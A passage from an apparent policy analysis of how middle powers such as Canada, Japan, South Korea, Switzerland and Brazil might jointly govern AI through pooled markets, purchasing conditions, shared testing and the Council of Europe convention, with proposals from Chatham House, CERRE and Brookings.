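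He proposed different coalitions for different subjects, depending on which countries shared an interest, rather than a permanent bloc. He argued that investing together in resilience costs less than every country building its own fortress. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies.

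The tariff deals of 2025 support Carney's diagnosis. Japan promised $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion in return for the same 15 percent tariff rate, and neither knew what the other would have accepted in a joint negotiation. Canada itself had acted alone when it withdrew its digital tax, which shows how hard his remedy is. Four days after the speech, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China.

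### What countries could pool

Acting together can mean four fairly separate things.

Middle powers could combine their markets. South Korea, Japan, Canada, Switzerland and Brazil together have about 440 million people, almost as many as the EU, and an economy a little over half the size of the EU's. A developer might skip Switzerland alone but would be unlikely to skip all five. However, they would count as one market only if they set the same requirements for developers, and their current laws differ widely.

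Governments can also buy together. According to Brookings, public bodies in the EU alone spend about €2 trillion a year, so purchasing gives governments much more influence than subsidies do. A shared list of purchasing conditions, such as test results and the right to move data to another supplier, would affect developers without requiring a new regulator. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour suppliers by nationality, but leave more room for conditions about security and performance.

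Shared testing has advanced furthest, through the international network of AI institutes. Its members include Japan, South Korea and Canada, but not Switzerland or Brazil.

Lastly, middle powers could recognise each other's checks. Singapore already does this with Finland, Germany and South Korea for the security labels on connected devices such as smart locks and cameras, so makers only have to test a device once. To do the same for AI, five countries would need either ten bilateral agreements or one joint agreement. At present there is little to recognise, because Japan and Canada require no checks. An agreement could start with a standard test summary like the one Christoph proposes for the EU's AI Office.

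### Three proposals

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and examines how a country can gain more control within that dependence. It describes four routes to what it calls "sovereign AI": specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two powers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries.

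These routes are easier to combine than they look in the list. South Korea specialises in memory chips and is aligned with Washington on supply chains. Kazakhstan hedges by joining both American and Chinese coalitions. Specialising gives a country something to bargain with, but few countries can do it. A country that hedges may lose the trust of both sides.

CERRE wants the EU to lead. It argues that governments can govern AI by regulating companies directly or by using competition policy to stop a few of them from becoming too powerful. Middle powers can do little with either, because they have no authority over the leading developers and stricter rules would put their own smaller firms further behind. The EU has more influence over the market through competition law and the Digital Markets Act. CERRE therefore proposes an alliance around moderate regulation, open trade in AI and support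 for open-weight models, so that AI becomes a cheap input that many companies supply.

CERRE considers the revised AI Act and the middle powers' own frameworks close enough in substance for this, despite the difference between statute and guidance. That is optimistic, because a duty that a regulator can enforce differs in substance from advice that a company may ignore, and South Korea's experience suggests that even two similar statutes leave companies with separate work to do. CERRE also describes middle powers as countries that typically have no AI legislation, which does not fit South Korea or Japan well. The EU would have to offer something in return, and so far it has not formally recognised any foreign AI framework.

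The Brookings proposal, "modular sovereignty", is more about industry than rules. Countries would share the parts of AI that need scale, such as computing power, large training runs and testing, and each would keep control of how it uses the results. Members could stay in Pax Silica for matters where their interests match Washington's and work separately on others. Access to the shared facilities would depend on what a country contributed, and large spending decisions would need a supermajority so that no single member could block them.

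Brookings recommends that the coalition build AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways rather than compete with ChatGPT. In these areas, a buyer may care more about who controls the system than about its price. Japan would bring robotics, South Korea memory chips, and Europe money and large customers. A first project could build on Japan's Noetra, which has 44 investors and aims to have a robotics model ready around 2030. China is already strong in this field and accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the coalition would compete for customers who refuse Chinese equipment.

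Europe's history offers a good and a bad precedent. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and binding orders from governments and airlines. Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure, had committees, standards and pilot schemes, but nobody was responsible for a product, and it produced no rival to the American cloud companies.

### Objections to acting together

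The countries involved want different things. South Korea earns a great deal from selling memory chips to American data centres and would lose if the American boom slowed. Brazil wants payment for its publishers and musicians. The Swiss government wants as little international governance as possible. Carney's looser coalitions get round this by letting countries join only what suits them, but members can also leave easily, which makes the coalitions easy for Washington to split.

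Money is another obstacle. Brookings estimates that its plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the funding now expected is only tens of billions. Five American companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The EU has cut its planned public money for large AI computing centres from €20 billion to €10 billion, and its members still compete over where to put them.

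Brookings expects Washington to react, perhaps with licence conditions on chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts or hints about defence. It notes that American companies also depend on European chip-making machines and Korean memory, but advises against using these as threats. The advice is prudent, partly because threatening to cut off memory chips would hurt Samsung and SK Hynix before it hurt the US government. But if the United States does retaliate, the coalition could do little except draw on stockpiles and wait.

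None of these countries has a frontier developer. South Korea is closer than most, with eight notable models in 2025 by one widely used count, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. A coalition could therefore share test results and refuse to buy unsafe models, but it could not decide how developers train them. This makes shared testing and purchasing conditions the more promising parts of the agenda for safety. They cost far less than data centres, and a government can use them even if the rest of the coalition breaks up.

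### The Council of Europe convention as a shared floor

Middle powers that want to act together already have one binding text, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, negotiated it with eleven non-member countries, including Canada, Japan and the United States.

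The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI used by public authorities respects principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They must assess its risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and give anyone whose rights it seriously affects enough information to challenge the result. Each party decides how to do this in its own law, whether through an AI act, as the EU intends, or through changes to existing statutes, as Switzerland is attempting.

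The convention has large gaps as a minimum standard. For private companies that do not act for the state, a party can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures", which might be guidance. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security work, and generally leaves out research on systems not yet in use. It sets no test for dangerous capabilities and has no court or fines. Parties report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss weak performance but not punish it.

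By the end of 2025 the EU and more than a dozen countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The United States signed under President Biden, but the present administration has shown no interest in ratifying. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory ratified it in its first year. Switzerland has made the convention the centre of its AI policy but has to finish its own legislation before ratifying.

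South Korea and Brazil, which have gone furthest towards binding rules of their own, did not take part in negotiating the convention. They can join only after it enters into force, and only if its members invite them. Until then, it mostly commits countries that already protect these rights in other ways, and gives their exporters no easier access to the EU.
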